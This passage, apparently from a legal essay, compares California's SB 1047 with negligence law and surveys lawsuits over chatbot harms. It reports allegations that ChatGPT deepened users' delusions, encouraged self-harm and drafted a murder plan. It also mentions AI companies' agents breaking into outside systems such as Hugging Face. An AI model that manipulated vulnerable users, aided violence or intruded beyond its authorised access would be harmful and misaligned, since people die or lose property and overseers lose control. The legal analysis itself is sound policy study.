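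The number of suits kept growing. In May 2026 the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died after mixing drugs and alcohol, sued OpenAI over advice they say ChatGPT gave him about combining them. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI skipped needed safety tests to keep up with Google. The company replied that the version of ChatGPT Nelson used was no longer available. The parents also invoked a new California law that stops developers from blaming a model's autonomy for harm.

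IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three more suits that lawyers filed in San Francisco in October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness, whose family says ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him death was freedom. The other two plaintiffs say months of manipulation by the chatbot made them psychotic. When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on 1 December 2026, the families did not yet know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

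### People harmed by a user

All of those plaintiffs used a chatbot or lost a relative who did. SB 1047 mostly addressed harm to people who might have no dealings with the model. The plaintiffs in some other suits are closer to that position.

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, and then himself. Her heirs sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in San Francisco that December. They say that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at his mother (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*). Their claim does not depend on Adams having used ChatGPT or accepted its terms. The suit, under the name of First County Bank, the executor of her estate, is one of the twelve that Murphy combined.

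Soelberg's own estate sued separately in federal court. OpenAI argued that two suits over the same events should not both proceed. On 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the federal suit, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he also refused to pause it. He reasoned that whether the model encouraged harm to others in a way that caused Adams's death was "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it encouraged Soelberg to harm himself, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026).

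Seeborg decided only whether both cases could proceed at the same time, not whether OpenAI owed a duty to either of the people who died. But the distinction he drew could matter later, because a court might recognise a duty to the son as a user but refuse to extend it to the mother.

Adams's case also differs from the misuse that SB 1047 addressed. The bill's typical wrongdoer already wants to attack a power grid and uses the model to learn how. Adams's heirs say that the model helped to give Soelberg his motive. If they are right, OpenAI resembles the radio station in *Weirum*, which urged its listeners to race. A developer whose model only supplies technical help is more like the gun maker in *Merrill*, whose customer's malice was entirely his own. A victory for Adams's heirs could therefore leave open whether developers are liable when their models supply only technical help.

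The suits over mass shootings are closer on this point. In February 2026 a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Seven families sued in federal court in San Francisco that April, claiming that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and never told the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). They also claim that the version of ChatGPT she used was dangerously defective. In September, students, teachers and others who had been at the school filed thirty more complaints. According to Bond (2026), these accuse OpenAI's executives of putting the company's public image ahead of public safety.

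The claim about not warning the police depends on a failure to act, and California usually imposes liability for that only where there is a special relationship. Psychotherapists have owed a duty to protect people whom their patients threaten since *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). The families would have to persuade a court that a company that monitors conversations is enough like a therapist to owe a similar duty. The defective design claim avoids that problem because it concerns the product OpenAI released. It is also closer to SB 1047, which focused more on what developers did before releasing a model than on monitoring individual customers afterwards.

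OpenAI has stated its position on misuse most plainly in a Florida lawsuit, in which a widow says ChatGPT helped a man plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. In its motion to dismiss, summarised in Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. It also raised a free speech defence. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her reply that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct. Wiener told legislators in 2024 that developers of open models would contest such claims. OpenAI is contesting them over a closed model, so its lawyers evidently do not regard a duty to protect strangers as settled law.

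Some victims are easier to identify in advance. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT reinforced a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a personalised plan to murder him. In another case, a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco because her former boyfriend had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her and she expected him to use it to plan threats. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on 6 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

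Kahn's order shows that a private lawsuit can sometimes lead to a safeguard before the worst harm occurs. But the woman knew who threatened her, said he had already harassed her and asked the court only to keep one account closed. The future victims of a cyberattack on a utility would not know in advance who would attack or which developer to sue.

None of these suits arose from the 2026 incidents in which AI companies' own agents broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A negligence claim over such a break-in would avoid the hardest question about duty, because the developer was running the agent itself and no criminal user was involved. Damage could be harder to prove, because under the economic loss rule a company that only paid for an investigation might recover nothing. A company whose property the agent damaged would have a much better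 claim.

### The Los Angeles social media trial

In the related field of social media, thousands of plaintiffs have sued companies over harm to children and teenagers. In early 2026, in the first of these cases to reach trial in Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman known by her initials, KGM, and awarded a combined $6 million, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026). Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the trial. Meta said it disagreed with the verdict.

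The case reached a jury because judges had distinguished a platform's design from its users' posts. Mondaq explains that Section 230 does not bar claims about a company's own design choices or its failure to warn users. Judges have also refused to treat the First Amendment as a complete defense to claims about warnings. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the Los Angeles cases, ruled in October 2023 that the plaintiffs could sue for negligence but not for product liability. Software companies in California may therefore be liable for careless design even if a judge decides that their software is not a product.

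This verdict weakens one part of the case against SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz had said that tort law put only limited liability on developers, and Ball had described a "liability wall" around software companies. Meta and YouTube lost despite their contracts and the difficulty of defining careful software design. But it's a single $6 million verdict, and judges elsewhere have been less receptive. In December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed *De Leon v. DraftKings*, a case about addictive gambling software, holding that New York law requires a physical injury for a product liability claim.

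Several later plaintiffs have also settled with some or all of the companies. One settled with every defendant except Meta, then withdrew the claims against Meta before an August trial. Another Los Angeles trial, against Meta and Snap, was due to open on 4 November 2026. Each verdict would help lawyers on both sides judge what a jury might do, though none would bind the judge in an AI case.

### From one victim to a catastrophe

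These cases support the claim that developers owed reasonable care before any legislature required it. The support is strongest for a duty to users. A chatbot company designs the product, can see the conversation and can end it. If its own staff have warned that a particular kind of user is likely to get hurt, a court does not need a new legal theory to find that the company should have been careful.

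Whether a developer had control is a harder question when it has published the model's weights. Conway required the defendants to be in a position to control the risk, and all the suits above concern services whose operators could block a request or close an account. A developer that has published its weights can do neither. It would argue that it had no control by the time of the crime, and the victims would reply that it had complete control when it chose to publish. *Garcia* does not settle whether control should be judged at the time of publication or at the time of the crime.

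The number of victims also matters. In *Kuciemba*, the court protected employers because it worried that recognising a duty would open defendants to an enormous number of claims. A California judge would have to consider the same worry in the blackout from the earlier example. A suit over one teenager's death raises it only if one considers the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT. The Tumbler Ridge suits involve more victims from a single crime, but they were all at one school and the alleged warning concerned one user. A blackout victim, by contrast, might be able to prove only that everybody in the industry knew such attacks were possible.

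Nelson's parents and the plaintiffs in the combined cases allege that OpenAI released its models without enough safety testing. This is where their suits most closely resemble SB 1047, which would have regulated that kind of conduct. If a jury agreed with them, its verdict would be evidence that reasonable care already included testing a model before release. It would not show how much testing a developer owed to people whom a third party might use the model to attack.

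No California appellate court appears to have decided whether an AI developer owes a duty of care to its users or to people its users harm. The plaintiffs' lawyers wrote of a "paucity of appellate authority" on harm from chatbots in their 2025 petition, which the San Francisco Superior Court later granted. In May 2026, National Law Review listed product status, Section 230 and free speech as unsettled, and predicted that such questions would reach the appellate courts before the end of the decade. Under Murphy's order, appeals in the twelve suits go to the First Appellate District in San Francisco. Adams's case is one of the twelve, so that court could eventually have to decide what a developer owes to strangers as well as to customers.

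## Whether the bill's duty matched the common-law duty

Even if Wiener was right that California negligence law already required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic misuse, SB 1047 could still have imposed a new burden by requiring more than that, or something different. The table compares the enrolled bill with negligence law.

| | Negligence law | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
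| Who owes the duty | Anyone whose conduct creates a risk to others | Developers of covered models |
| When a breach has legal consequences | Once somebody suffers harm | From before the first training run |
| Harm to guard against | Injury and property damage of any size | Critical harm only |
| Standard | Reasonable care | Reasonable care for tests and safeguards, fixed rules for much of the rest |
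| Link to the harm | The defendant's carelessness was a substantial factor and no superseding cause intervened | The model "caused or materially enabled" it |
| Information available elsewhere | Helps to show that the model made no difference | Outside the bill if an ordinary person could reasonably get it |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Careless if a reasonable developer would have held it back | Forbidden if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
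| What competitors do | Evidence of care, but not decisive | The same |
| Plans, audits and reports | Optional, but can be evidence of care | Compulsory |

### What developers had to guard against

SB 1047 applied earlier than negligence law because its duty concerned the model rather than an injury. The clause on protocols assumed that developers had a duty to take reasonable care to avoid "producing" a dangerous model. Another clause imposed a duty directly, requiring developers to take reasonable care to adopt any other appropriate measures to keep their models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm. The Attorney General therefore would not have needed to rely on tort law for the duty.

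In a negligence case after a disaster, a jury would also examine how the developer had trained and tested the model, so the two laws would often have applied to the same decisions. The harms they covered differed more. The blackout in the earlier example killed twelve people, burned $80 million of property and cost undamaged businesses $600 million of income. The bill defined neither "mass casualties" nor "damage". Twelve deaths may be too few to be mass casualties, and the blackout reaches the $500 million damage threshold only if lost income counts as damage.

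Those businesses would almost certainly recover nothing under negligence law. If lost income counted as damage under SB 1047, the bill would have required developers to guard against a loss that victims cannot recover in tort. If it did not, the bill would probably not have covered the blackout, although the families of the dead could still have sued for negligence.

### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

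Until August 2024, SB 1047 required a developer's safety protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that following it would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That standard concerned how confident the developer could be in the result, whereas the common-law duty of care concerns what the developer does.

Suppose a developer runs every known test of whether its model can help someone make a pathogen, and the model passes them all, but the developer's own scientists think the tests miss much of what models can do. The developer may well have taken reasonable care, since it did everything anyone knew how to do. Its scientists would find it harder to say that the tests gave them reasonable assurance. The gap between the two standards is narrower than this example suggests, because reasonable care can also mean holding a model back when the tests are poor and the possible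 harm is enormous.

Opponents often described the earlier standard as a guarantee. According to Brookings, critics said that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model would cause a catastrophe, and researchers at Caltech called that degree of confidence "virtually impossible". Brookings considered this a misrepresentation because, under the bill, reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. That criticism is fair, but the definition only ruled out certainty and did not indicate how much confidence was enough. Financial auditors use the same phrase to mean a high but not absolute level of confidence.

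Even a favourable analysis written for a June hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), described the original developer as "responsible for guaranteeing the safety" of its model after other people had fine-tuned it with up to almost a third of the original computing power. The committee doubted that developers could do this. It cited OpenAI's claim that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (small units of text) by the committee's estimate. According to a leaked description, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens.

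The timing of the assurance was another problem. The California Chamber of Commerce complained of a "catch-22" in the limited duty exemption, because a developer had to clear a model before training it but could test for hazardous capabilities only by training it. Even after the committee removed the exemption, the protocol still had to identify specific tests before training that would provide reasonable assurance.

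The August amendments dealt with both problems by replacing "assurance" with "care" and requiring developers to record their specific tests before release instead of before training. Calvin explained, much as opponents had been arguing, that models can behave unexpectedly, that nobody can foresee every harm and that a developer may be unable to specify its tests in advance.

The change resolved the complaint that the bill demanded a guarantee, but not the complaint that its standard was vague. Brookings thought the change probably made the bill less rigorous on safety but more legally certain, since reasonable care has hundreds of years of precedent behind it. However, none of that precedent involved testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities, and Ball still found the amended standard murky. SC Media quotes another critic, Grace, who asked of reasonable care, "Who evaluates this? A government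 board?" A court would have evaluated it, as in any negligence case. The Board of Frontier Models had no power to decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

In a letter of 19 August published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), members of Congress said the amendments added flexibility and clarity, but they still saw "substantial problems" with the way the bill was constructed. Anthropic (2024), which had proposed many of the changes, was more positive. It told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's proposal, and that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, though it was not certain of this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed "clarifying the standard of care" among the bill's advantages, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

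### How a court would have judged care

Part of that clarification was a list of four considerations that the August amendments added. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court was to treat all of them as "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully the developer implemented and followed it;
- whether the protocol was inferior, comparable or superior, in quality and implementation, to those of developers of comparably powerful models;
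- the quality and rigour with which the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risk of critical harm.

The comparison with other developers follows a rule about industry custom. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed the weather reports that would have sent them into port. Tug owners did not generally supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner responsible anyway. He reasoned that a trade's usual practice is good evidence of reasonable care, but that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. California jurors may likewise consider custom, but it does not bind them.

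Under either law, a developer whose protocol matched its competitors' would have had good evidence of care but could still have lost, and one with a worse protocol could still have shown that it was careful in other ways. SB 1047 would also have required developers to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In *Guide to SB 1047*, a favourable reading of the August text, the blogger thezvi calls "shall consider" a weak standard and takes it to mean that such guidance counts toward what is reasonable. Courts in negligence cases use voluntary standards in much the same way.

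The bill gave documentation more weight than negligence law does. If a small team tested its model well but kept poor records, the records would mainly make the testing harder to prove in a negligence case. Under SB 1047, documentation was itself one of the considerations in judging a developer's care, so the team could have looked less careful even if everyone agreed on what it had done. But the bill did not stop a court from considering other evidence, and on the whole this part of it stays close to the common law.

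### "Materially enabled" and the criminal's other options

Under California negligence law, the defendant's carelessness must have been a substantial factor in the harm. SB 1047 instead used the phrase "caused or materially enabled". The August amendments added the word "materially".

Supporters thought the new phrase meant roughly what tort law already required. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicts that judges would often ask whether the criminal could have caused the harm without the developer's activities. On thezvi's reading, the model had to contribute significantly and make a real difference to the outcome, and courts would probably have required this even without the word "materially". Both readings are sensible, but neither is in the bill, and they leave hard cases open. If a model cuts an attacker's preparation from two years to six months, the attacker might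 eventually have succeeded without it, and the word "materially" does not settle whether the model enabled the attack.

The bill also differed from negligence law in what had to cause the harm. Negligence law requires the defendant's carelessness to have caused it, but the bill's definition of critical harm refers to the model, and a careful developer can release a model that later enables an attack. One exclusion required the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model to have contributed to the harm, but a careful release could meet this requirement. thezvi writes that harm counted only if the developer's failure to take reasonable care caused it, which goes further than the definition.

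His reading is closer to the bill's penalty clause, which allowed a penalty for actual harm only if the violation caused that harm. Elsewhere in the bill, the definition mostly identified the risks a developer had to plan for. A broad definition suits that purpose because a developer deciding which attacks to test for cannot consider only those that would later turn out to be its fault.

The word "enabled" also implies that somebody else commits the harmful act. If the Attorney General sued, a developer would have had little room to argue that it owed strangers no duty or that the criminal's decision was a superseding cause. Limiting these arguments departs further from the common law than the word "materially" does.

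The exclusion for public information went through three versions. In spring, a harm counted only if it would have been "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection worried that this would excuse the maker of an autonomous robot that stabbed people, because the maker could just as easily have stabbed them himself. Its June amendments instead excluded harm from publicly accessible information. The enrolled bill excluded harm from information only if "an ordinary person" could reasonably get that information from sources other than a covered model. Calvin gave the example of a model that puts together obscure virology papers well enough for somebody to make and release a bioweapon. That harm would have counted even if the papers were public.

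SB 1047 excluded harms caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found without the model. This exclusion resembles the common-law question of whether the harm would have happened anyway, but the two tests can lead to different results. Suppose a trained virologist carries out an attack using information a model gathered from published papers, which he would have found himself. A negligence claim against the developer would probably fail because the model made no difference. The exclusion would not have applied, because an ordinary person could not have assembled the information, so the developer would have had to argue that its model did not materially enable the attack.

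The result reverses if a model gives an attacker instructions that are also on a popular website he never thought to visit. The bill excluded that harm. In a negligence case, the victims could at least argue that he would not have attacked without the model, though they would have trouble showing that the developer was careless to provide information that any search engine would have turned up.

In a negligence case, a developer could argue that its carelessness made no difference because the criminal would have gotten the same help from a competitor's covered model. Under SB 1047, information from another covered model did not count as publicly accessible, so two developers of equally dangerous models could not each rely on the other's model to qualify for the exclusion for publicly accessible information.

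### The ban on release at unreasonable risk

Section 22603(c) barred a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Unlike the clause on safeguards, this provision did not mention reasonable care.

This omission could have made the ban stricter than negligence law. Suppose a developer tests its model as well as anyone could, finds no serious danger and releases it. A month later, a researcher discovers a simple way to make the model design a nerve agent. Under negligence law, the release was not careless if no reasonable developer would have found that method. The release might still have broken the ban, depending on what "unreasonable risk" means. If a court judged the risk by what a careful developer could have known on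 the day of release, the ban would match negligence law. But a developer could have broken the ban without being careless if the court judged the risk by how dangerous the model really was.

The legislative history gives some support to the stricter reading. The spring version told developers to "refrain" from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was concerned that this "only requires that a developer try their best not to release it" and replaced it with an outright prohibition. A court might also notice that the legislature wrote "take reasonable care" in nearby clauses but not in the prohibition. The four considerations for judging care would not strictly have applied to the prohibition either, because they concerned the reasonable care that the section required.

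The other reading is still more likely. A risk is hard to call unreasonable without asking who could have known of it and how burdensome it would have been to avoid. The sponsors' guide also defines the term by what a reasonable person would find acceptable. thezvi assumes this reading when he argues that the ban would have stopped only releases that were already negligent. He may well be right, but the legislature could have removed the doubt with a few more words.

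The legislature also narrowed the ban by changing one word. The June text prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk that a model "can" cause or enable a critical harm, and the enrolled bill changed "can" to "will". A model with good safeguards might be able to explain how to make a nerve agent but be very unlikely to do so. The June wording might have prohibited releasing that model, while the final wording emphasized the likelihood of harm, as negligence law does.

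### Duties with no common-law counterpart

The rest of the bill has less to do with negligence. Before training began, a developer had to be able to shut down the training run and any copies or derivatives of the model that it controlled. A company can usually switch off a model that runs on its own servers, and a jury might well call it careless if it could not. But SB 1047 required this capability in every case, while the common law would require it only if the danger justified the burden of the precaution.

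SB 1047's requirement that a developer implement its safety protocol "as written" was more unusual. In California, a jury may hear about a company's own safety rules, but breaking them does not by itself make the company negligent. If a grocer's manual calls for a floor check every fifteen minutes and the clerk checks every half hour, the grocer may still have been careful enough. Under SB 1047, a developer that promised ten rounds of testing in its protocol and ran eight would have broken the law, even if a careful competitor had run only five.

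That gave developers a reason to promise less. The bill limited this incentive because the protocol still had to satisfy the duty of reasonable care, and a court would have compared it with other developers' protocols. The developer could withhold parts of the published copy only as reasonably needed to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and it had to publish any material change within 30 days.

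Each year, an auditor had to assess the developer's internal controls and list any violations. Negligence law has no equivalent requirement, although a company can hire an auditor as a precaution. thezvi called the audit the first requirement in the bill that one might reasonably say imposed a real and otherwise unnecessary cost. He still thought it affordable, citing his own lightly traded prediction market, which gave an 81 percent chance that an audit would be available for under $500,000. That would be half a percent of the computing cost of a $100 million model. The market is weak evidence for the price, but an audit would have to cost many times more to matter much to a company that can train such a model.

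The first signed statement of compliance was due within 30 days of a model's release. It had to include an assessment of the critical harms the model might cause and the risk that following the protocol would not prevent them. The signing officer also had to explain how they had checked that the company was complying.

Earlier versions of the bill required the officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, which led to warnings that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Brookings explains that perjury in California requires wilfully stating something one knows is false. An honest but mistaken prediction would not have been perjury. Prosecutors rarely charge perjury, though some critics feared that an ambitious one might threaten a developer with it. Because the penalty applied to lying rather than carelessness, removing it made the bill less frightening to executives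 without changing how carefully they had to develop models.

Finally, the bill gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after learning of it or having enough facts to reasonably believe it had happened. Such incidents included theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of the controls on a model, and a model acting on its own other than at a user's request, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The common law sometimes requires a warning to people in danger, as in *Tarasoff*, but it does not impose a general duty to report near misses to the state. thezvi compares the deadline to the rules for reporting cybersecurity incidents, which come from regulation, not tort law.

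One of the bill's duties required developers to take reasonable care to make a model's actions, and any critical harm they caused, traceable to the model. The standard is the same as in negligence law, but the purpose is different. A careless driver has to pay for an accident, but negligence law did not require drivers to make their cars easy to identify beforehand.

### Whether careful developers would do it anyway

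Supporters replied that responsible developers were already doing much of this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and procedures that developers "already claim to implement". It concluded that the requirements were not onerous.

The bill's duty partly matched the common-law duty on protocols and testing. THE Journal reports Amodei's view that the bill required protocols similar to those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but that some companies had no such protocol or had been vague about theirs, and that nothing protected the public against misleading claims about them. He therefore considered the requirement a major improvement. The duty would have been light for developers that already had good protocols and heavier for the others, which was much of its purpose. The match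 is weaker for annual compliance audits and reports to the Attorney General, since a developer could reasonably believe that it was reducing risk without them.

Requiring a precaution changes developers' legal position even if they already take it voluntarily. Under negligence law, a developer may skip a precaution if it has a good reason or a better alternative, and a jury then judges its conduct as a whole, but a fixed requirement removes that choice.

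Suppose SB 1047 had become law and a developer had released a covered model in early 2026. The developer had a better safety protocol than its competitors. It paid outside experts to attack the model, fixed what they found, and watched closely for misuse. In November its auditor withdrew because of a conflict of interest. Every other qualified firm was busy, and the year ended without an audit. Nobody had been hurt, and the model posed no unusual danger.

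The developer has not been negligent. Its conduct was at least as careful as a reasonable developer's, and there is no victim to bring a claim. But it has broken SB 1047, because the audit requirement made no exception for a good excuse. thezvi wrote that a developer with an adequate protocol could violate the August text only by failing to take reasonable care or to follow its own procedures. This example shows that he was wrong, unless every duty in the bill counts as part of reasonable care. The Attorney General could have sued over the missed audit, although the bill allowed no civil penalty for it without harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

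Suppose that a criminal uses the model the following spring to cause a disaster. In a negligence case, the missed audit would help the victims prove causation only if an audit would probably have exposed a weakness and fixing it would probably have prevented the attack. If the criminal used a method that no auditor would have found, an audit would not have prevented the harm, but the developer would still have violated the bill the year before.

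## Attorney General enforcement before any harm

In the last example, no private person could sue the developer for negligence over the missed audit, because nobody had been hurt. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have sued. The remedies he could have sought changed over the summer of 2024, and people on both sides of the debate misdescribed his powers.

### What the state could ask for

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in June, the Attorney General needed reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the bill. He could seek an injunction, a full shutdown, deletion of the model and its weights, or damages for the people affected, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The committee mentioned no such condition for the civil penalty, which was up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding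 labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for a later one.

The July version seems to have still allowed penalties without any harm. The legislative tracking site Plural Policy summarises that version as letting either the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner sue over acts the bill made unlawful. Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July that the state could seek large penalties "even if no actual harm has occurred".

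The August amendments roughly reversed this arrangement. They added a harm requirement to penalties and left injunctions without one.

| Remedy | Condition in the June text | Condition in the enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction | Harm or an imminent threat | A violation |
| Shutdown or deletion of the model | Harm or an imminent threat | Not listed, though a court could grant other appropriate relief |
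| Civil penalty | None reported beyond a violation | Death, bodily harm, property harm, theft or an imminent threat |
| Damages | Harm or an imminent threat | None stated, though damages normally require a loss |

The enrolled text let the Attorney General sue "for a violation of this chapter" and listed the available remedies. Section 22606(a)(4), the item on injunctions, consisted of the words "Injunctive or declaratory relief". (Declaratory relief is a court's ruling on what the law requires.) The penalty item, three paragraphs earlier, contained a detailed harm requirement, so a developer would have had trouble persuading a judge that an unstated one applied to injunctions. The item on injunctions also lacked the penalty item's limit to violations from 2026 onward.

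Suppose a developer planned to release a covered model in two weeks, and an employee told the Attorney General that it had skipped half the tests in its safety protocol. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have demanded the unredacted protocol and asked a judge to delay the release until the developer ran the tests, without showing that anyone had been harmed.

The Attorney General might not have needed to prove that anyone was about to get hurt. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a dispute over a hazardous waste site, the California Supreme Court made preliminary injunctions easier for governments to obtain. If a law specifically authorises an injunction and the government shows that it will probably win, the judge presumes that the violation would hurt the public more than the order would hurt the defendant. If the developer showed that a delay would do it grave harm, for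 example by costing it a round of investment, the judge would weigh the actual harm on each side.

### The size of the penalties

The enrolled bill capped the penalty based on the market price of the computing power used to train the model. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the cap was $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

Those limits applied to each violation, and the bill didn't cap a developer's total. If three violations each caused some harm, the state could have asked for $140 million: $20 million for the first and $60 million for each of the other two. The developer would no doubt have replied that its failures amounted to one violation, and the bill's text gives little guidance on that point. The bill did cap the total for companies that run computing clusters and for auditors, at $10 million for related violations.

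Damages were separate from penalties, so if a violation led to a fire that destroyed a $5 million warehouse, the state could have sought the $5 million as well as a penalty of up to $20 million. It could also have sought punitive damages under California's usual rule, which requires clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice. The June text described the damages as going to "persons aggrieved". The enrolled bill dropped those words from its list of remedies and did not specify whose losses the state could claim. The penalties would have gone into a state fund for law enforcement.

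### Whether the state had to wait for a catastrophe

In his letter of 1 July 2024, Wiener wrote that a developer could be liable under the bill only if its model caused a catastrophe. That was wrong for the bill's text that summer, because the remedies that required harm or a threat did not require a catastrophe. If Anthropic and the Assembly committee read the penalty provision correctly, the state could also have sought a penalty from a developer that had harmed nobody.

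Wiener may have been thinking only of compensation, but a founder who read his letter would have concluded that the state could not act until a disaster had happened.

His description fits the enrolled bill better, since most penalties then required somebody to get hurt or lose property, but it still overstates how much harm the bill required. The penalty provision refers to "death or bodily harm to another human" and "harm to property", without setting a minimum number of victims or a minimum value of property damage. The legislature had carefully defined critical harm but did not use the term here.

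Readers disagreed in 2024 about when a developer would have to pay penalties under SB 1047. Some thought it would pay only after a critical harm. Others noticed that the penalty provision contained no $500 million threshold and concluded that a single death might be enough. Someone on the first side replied that critical harm still mattered, because a developer violated the bill only if it was careless about the risk of one.

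Both sides were partly right. Suppose a developer never tests whether its model can help with cyberattacks on hospitals and other critical infrastructure. A teenager uses the model to shut down one small clinic, and a patient dies. The attack causes neither mass casualties nor anything close to $500 million in damage. But the developer violated a duty concerning critical harms, and if proper testing would have led it to block the teenager's requests, the violation caused the death. The state could then have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute.

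The result is different if the same model recommends the wrong dose of a heart drug to one user, who dies. The developer might owe the user's family compensation for negligence, but it would owe the state a penalty only if it had also neglected a duty under the bill and that neglect had caused the death. Failing to test the model for cyberattacks would not have caused it. The bill therefore allowed penalties without a catastrophe, but only for violations related to catastrophic risk.

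Accounts of the August amendments made a different mistake. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that supported the bill, published *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*, which cites TechCrunch for the amendments. The article reports that the Attorney General could previously sue for negligence before a catastrophe but could now seek only an injunction, and only "after an event". Marcus similarly complained that the state could no longer use the bill until something terrible had happened.

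The enrolled text did not limit injunctions to cases where harm had already occurred. The state could also seek some penalties before any harm if a violation posed an imminent threat to public safety. Releasing a model that the developer knew would provide working instructions for a nerve agent would probably have met that standard, but a late audit of a safe model would not have.

The amendments substantially limited when the state could seek a penalty. Under the July version, it could apparently have sought one for a violation alone, such as an inadequate protocol. By the end of August, it could only have asked a judge to order the developer to fix the protocol, unless the violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat.

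### Anthropic's case for waiting

Anthropic had asked for much of that change. In its July letter, Anthropic supported the bill only if the legislature amended it, mainly to deter harm through liability rather than enforce prescribed standards before harm occurred.

Anthropic argued mainly that too little was known about what worked. Regulation before harm might suit a mature industry, the company wrote, but people were still doing original research on AI safety, and the state could easily require the wrong precautions. As evidence, it cited its experience with its own Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan for testing its models and adding safeguards as the models became more dangerous. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the policy, yet they found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. If the people who wrote a safety plan could not tell what it required,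 a state agency that had never built a frontier model would probably do no better.

Anthropic wanted the state to require each developer to publish a protocol but let the developer decide its content. If a weakness in the protocol then materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had committed the crime. Anthropic thought this would give developers a reason to use what they knew about their own models. It also hoped to win over people who doubted that AI posed catastrophic risks, since they could choose not to guard against those risks "at their own peril".

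The letter's last point is its weakest. A developer that wrongly dismisses the risk of a catastrophe may lose its own money, but other people bear most of the danger.

Anthropic's detailed proposals kept some enforcement before harm. They let the state act against a developer that failed to write, publish or follow a protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. Anthropic also accepted that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse, because they can train a model to refuse to help a terrorist plan an attack, while a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using its laptop to plan one. The company called the bill mostly a way of "strengthening and clarifying existing tort law" to account for this unusual feature of AI. "Strengthening" and "clarifying" fit together awkwardly, for the same reasons that "clarifies" was an awkward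 word for Wiener to use.

The disagreement over pre-harm enforcement was therefore narrower than it sounded. Both Anthropic's proposal and the July text would have let the state enforce a developer's own promises before any harm occurred. The July text would also have let the state argue at that stage that the promises were inadequate and seek a penalty on that ground.

The legislature went about halfway toward meeting Anthropic's requests. It changed the standard of care, removed the Frontier Model Division, and dropped the explicit power to order a model's deletion, but it refused to extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days, as Anthropic had asked.

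Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the amendments had substantially narrowed enforcement before harm, but that two parts of it still worried the company, one of which was the audit system. California's Government Operations Agency could have issued binding rules for auditors, who would then have had to judge whether developers had complied with the whole section of the bill, including its duties of reasonable care. Developers could have ignored an auditor's recommendations, but the agency might still have shaped what counted as reasonable care by telling auditors what to look for.

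Anthropic noted that the Attorney General could still use an injunction to enforce the entire bill before any harm, and called it "a vector for overreach". Anthropic's reading is more accurate than the press account.

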